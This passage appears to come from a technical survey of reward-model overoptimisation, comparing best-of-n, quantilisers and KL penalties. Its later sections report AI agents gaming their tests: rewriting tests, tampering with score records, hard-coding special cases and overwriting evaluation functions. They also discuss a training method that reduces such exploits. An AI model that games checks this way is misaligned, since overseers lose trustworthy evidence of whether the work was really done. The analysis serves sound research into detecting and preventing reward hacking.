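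In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

A simple case shows why the peak occurs. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its score percentile, except in the top 5 per cent, where the scores are false and the answers are worthless. The table gives the average true quality.

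| n | Best-of-n | Quantiliser with p = 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0 |

The quantiliser has the higher peak, about 0.69 at p = 0.31, as given by the formula p = √(2k), but it also collapses sooner. With p = 0.1, half of its eligible answers are worthless, while the best of ten is worthless only 40 per cent of the time. Designers who badly underestimate the errors are therefore better off with best-of-n.

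Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the true quality of best-of-n answers either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. Their HedgeTune algorithm uses this result to find the best n from a sample of answers with both observed and true scores. This calibration requires true scores, which could come from a slower and more reliable judge, for example.

They also test a softer rule, which draws n answers and picks one at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. In an artificial test with 60,000 answers, they reversed the scores of the top 5 per cent. From about n = 50, the tuned soft rule had around 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-n. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried the same rule on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, with 75 candidates for each choice.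 No single setting was best at both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

### How large the decline is in practice

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the decline on questions with known answers. A small Llama model wrote up to 512 answers per question. They compared selection by reward-model score with two alternatives that penalise unusual answers. To calculate the penalty, they trained a network on the model's typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. A large prediction error indicates that an answer is unusual and that its score is therefore less trustworthy. The table shows peak accuracy, then accuracy at n = 512, both in per cent.

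| Test | Score only | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BBH-Hard. The cap stayed at 512 because it depends only on the number of samples, but the penalty changed which answers were chosen. On MATH-500 and BBH-Hard, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the score worked best. Carey's imitators similarly did better than his quantilisers in two of three tasks, so it is worth comparing against a method that ignores the reward here too.

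With a better reward model, selection can be much stronger without lowering accuracy. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) drew 8,192 answers per GSM8K question from Phi-3-Mini. Selecting with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to ordinary answers, but selecting with a 7-billion-parameter one raised it by 13.1 per cent.

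Huang and colleagues also derive a bound on the quality lost relative to a good policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, it is

loss ≤ C/n + √n × ε

C measures how much more likely the good policy is than the original model to produce the good policy's answers, and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers. The first term shrinks as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term follows from the cap by the hidden-cost argument, with squared error in place of harm. If the squared error averages ε² over ordinary answers, it averages at most nε² over selected ones, so the average error is at most √n × ε.

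The best n grows in proportion to (C/ε)^(2/3). If the reward model's error falls to an eighth of its original value, the best n becomes four times as large and the guaranteed loss falls to about a quarter. Designers who don't know ε can't calculate n from this formula, just as they can't set p without an estimate of k.

The true gain also depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a much larger reward model. For each, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true gain. That gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40 per cent. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted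 almost as well.

In their theory, both the KL divergence and log M limit the gain, so selecting more strongly than the data supports doesn't help further. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is usually taken to be log n − (n − 1)/n. The useful number of samples therefore grows as a power of the number of comparisons, while the gain grows very slowly.

### Errors among the best answers

Scoring errors matter more among high-scoring answers than among low-scoring ones. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a model trained to maximise its score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. As in Marklund and colleagues' model, the optimal policy weights answers exponentially, here by e^(score/β). If scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the top tenth of answers gets 63 per cent of the probability and the bottom half gets less than 1 per cent, so the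 order of answers within the bottom half has almost no effect.

Zhang and colleagues calculated what happens when the reward model reverses the order of some answers. Errors among the best answers did little harm under light optimisation, but the optimised model's win rate against the original model collapsed as optimisation increased. If the reward model ranked the top 10 per cent correctly and misgraded the rest, the win rate still came close to the best possible at moderate KL divergence.

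Unlike best-of-n, a quantiliser ignores the order of answers within its top share. Suppose the reward model correctly identifies the best tenth of answers but ranks them in reverse. A quantiliser with p = 0.1 still draws answers with an average true percentile of 95. As n grows, best-of-n increasingly selects the worst answers in this group, and the average true percentile of its answers approaches 90.

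The quantiliser is as likely to draw a worthless answer that scores in the top tenth as an equally common excellent one. Drawing from the top share therefore protects against a reward model that confuses great answers with excellent ones, but only dilutes the effect of errors that put bad answers in that share. It also makes no use of any ability the reward model has to tell great answers from excellent ones.

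Zhang and colleagues instead try to improve that ability. They score answers against rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria, and ask a language model to add criteria that distinguish pairs of very good answers. They then train a model on the resulting scores. Refining the rubrics with varied, high-quality pairs raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7 to 34.4 per cent on medical questions, and from 37.2 to 49.6 per cent on financial ones. When scores are this informative, sampling from a large top share of answers would give up real quality.

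### What a KL penalty limits

The KL penalty that Zhang and colleagues analyse is standard in RLHF. It limits the model's average drift but sets no fixed cap on how much more likely a single answer can become. Suppose training raises the probability of one harmful answer from one in a million to one in a hundred and scales down all the others by the same factor. The harmful answer is now 10,000 times as likely, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.08. Best-of-2 has a higher KL divergence, 0.19, even though it can at most double any answer's probability.

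This can happen because the weighting is exponential. With β = 0.1, a score of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If nearly all ordinary answers score close to 0, a very rare answer that scores 1 becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

Huang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues applied to time shares. The optimal policy then gives no weight to answers below a cut-off, and above it the weight rises linearly with the score. A quantiliser also has a cut-off, but it weights all answers above it equally. With scores between 0 and 1, no answer becomes more than about 1/β times as likely as before, or about ten times when β = 0.1.

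The next table compares the methods when each answer's score is its percentile. In the middle columns, every cap is fixed at 10, and in the last two, every KL divergence is fixed at 2.30.

| Method | Average percentile, cap 10 | KL divergence, cap 10 | Average percentile, KL 2.30 | Cap, KL 2.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | 95.0 | 2.30 | 95.0 | 10 |
| χ² penalty | 93.3 | 1.80 | 96.0 | 16 |
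| Best-of-n | 90.9 | 1.40 | 96.3 | 26 |
| KL penalty | 90.0 | 1.30 | 96.3 | 27 |

The quantiliser scores highest at a fixed cap, as it must by Taylor's theorem, but lowest at a fixed KL divergence. The choice of limit should therefore depend on which errors designers fear. The cap is the relevant limit if one rare answer could be disastrous. If errors are small and widely spread, limiting KL divergence instead allows a higher score.

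The evidence for the KL penalty itself is weak. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Gao and colleagues found that it raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Huang and colleagues report that their method tended to be more accurate on average than best-of-n with 8,192 samples, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. They also chose the best β for each test, which designers could not do without the correct answers.

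### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a case where a KL penalty can fail completely. It treats the observed reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high observed reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and being no more useful.

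Suppose the error exceeds a million for one answer in a trillion. A policy that gives such answers once in 100,000 times raises the average reward by at least 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.00015, so a penalty on KL divergence barely increases.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. They concede that independence probably fails in practice.

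They also consider an agent that picks at random among answers whose reward exceeds a threshold, which is effectively a quantiliser. If the reward errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true quality, the average true quality of its answers returns to that of the original model as the threshold rises. Suppose one answer in a thousand gets an enormous false bonus, whatever its quality. A quantiliser with p = 0.001 draws only from those answers, so its choices are no better on average than the original model's. With p = 0.1, answers with the bonus make up only 1 per cent of those it draws from.

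Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the KL failure. But squeezing the scores into a fixed range doesn't change the order of the answers, so it doesn't help the quantiliser, which benefits only from a larger p.

Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested appeared mostly light-tailed. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 answers from a Llama model, and also searched directly for sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced their highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They warn that future reward sources may have heavier tails.

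Later results are compatible with light tails but do not prove that the tails are light. Aouad and colleagues' theory assumes normally distributed true rewards, which are light-tailed, and its predictions closely fitted their measurements. However, they measured average gains, which can look regular even if a few extreme errors exist. Huang and colleagues' bound requires a finite mean squared error, so it does not apply if the tails are heavy enough to make that error infinite.

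### When many high scorers cheat

Agents that write and run code are often scored by pass-or-fail tests, where quantilising adds little. Every passing run has the top score, so a quantiliser with a threshold above 0 chooses from the same runs as a maximiser that breaks ties at random. For both, the risk of choosing a run that exploits the tests depends on the share of passing runs that do so. Lowering the threshold to 0 would only add failing runs.

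*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as compression. A scorer reduces many features of a run to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. Agents can also rewrite the tests or tamper with the records the score depends on.

The share of exploits among passing runs can be high even if exploits are rare overall. Suppose an agent exploits the tests in 2 per cent of its runs. On an easy task, where it passes honestly 40 per cent of the time, about 5 per cent of passing runs are exploits. On a hard task with an honest pass rate of 1 per cent, two-thirds are. Best-of-100 on the hard task finds a passing run in 95 per cent of attempts and returns an exploit in about 63 per cent of attempts. A high success rate on hard tasks may therefore be a sign that the agent is exploiting the tests.

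Published rates need careful reading for this reason. The 80 per cent figure for Claude Opus 4.6 on MirrorCode, for example, counts attempted exploits. If a quarter of those exploits and all the honest attempts succeeded, exploits would make up half the passing runs. If all the exploits succeeded, they would make up at least 80 per cent.

In June 2026, METR published estimates of the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimates ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. Sampling from the top-scoring runs can't resolve this difference, because the dispute is about how to score the runs.

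### Changing the behaviour instead of the selection

When exploits are common, reducing them in the base distribution helps more than adjusting p. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification* (ICLR 2026) proposes one way to do this, called recontextualisation. Developers have the model answer under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then train it as though those answers had followed a prompt that permits misbehaviour. The model learns to behave well even when its instructions permit misbehaviour, without any change to the reward.

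The paper reports that this prevented models from learning to favour evaluation metrics over the quality of their chat responses, write special cases that pass incorrect tests, or overwrite the evaluation function instead of writing correct code.

The observed reward a model loses by avoiding an exploit depends on how much more the exploit earns than honest work. If a test is wrong, a correct program fails it but a program with a special case passes, so a model that stops writing special cases loses the whole reward for that test. Where honest work can also earn full marks, avoiding the exploit need not reduce observed reward. A quantiliser usually gives up some observed reward even when the tests are sound.

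Recontextualisation doesn't cap unforeseen harm, and it works only if the discouraging prompt changes what the model does. But it can reduce the observed reward that quantilising gives up by drawing at random. If it cut the average hidden cost k from 0.02 to 0.005 and scores remained uniform, the best p would halve, and the average sacrifice would fall from 0.10 to 0.05. Any reward that the exploits used to earn would be an additional loss.
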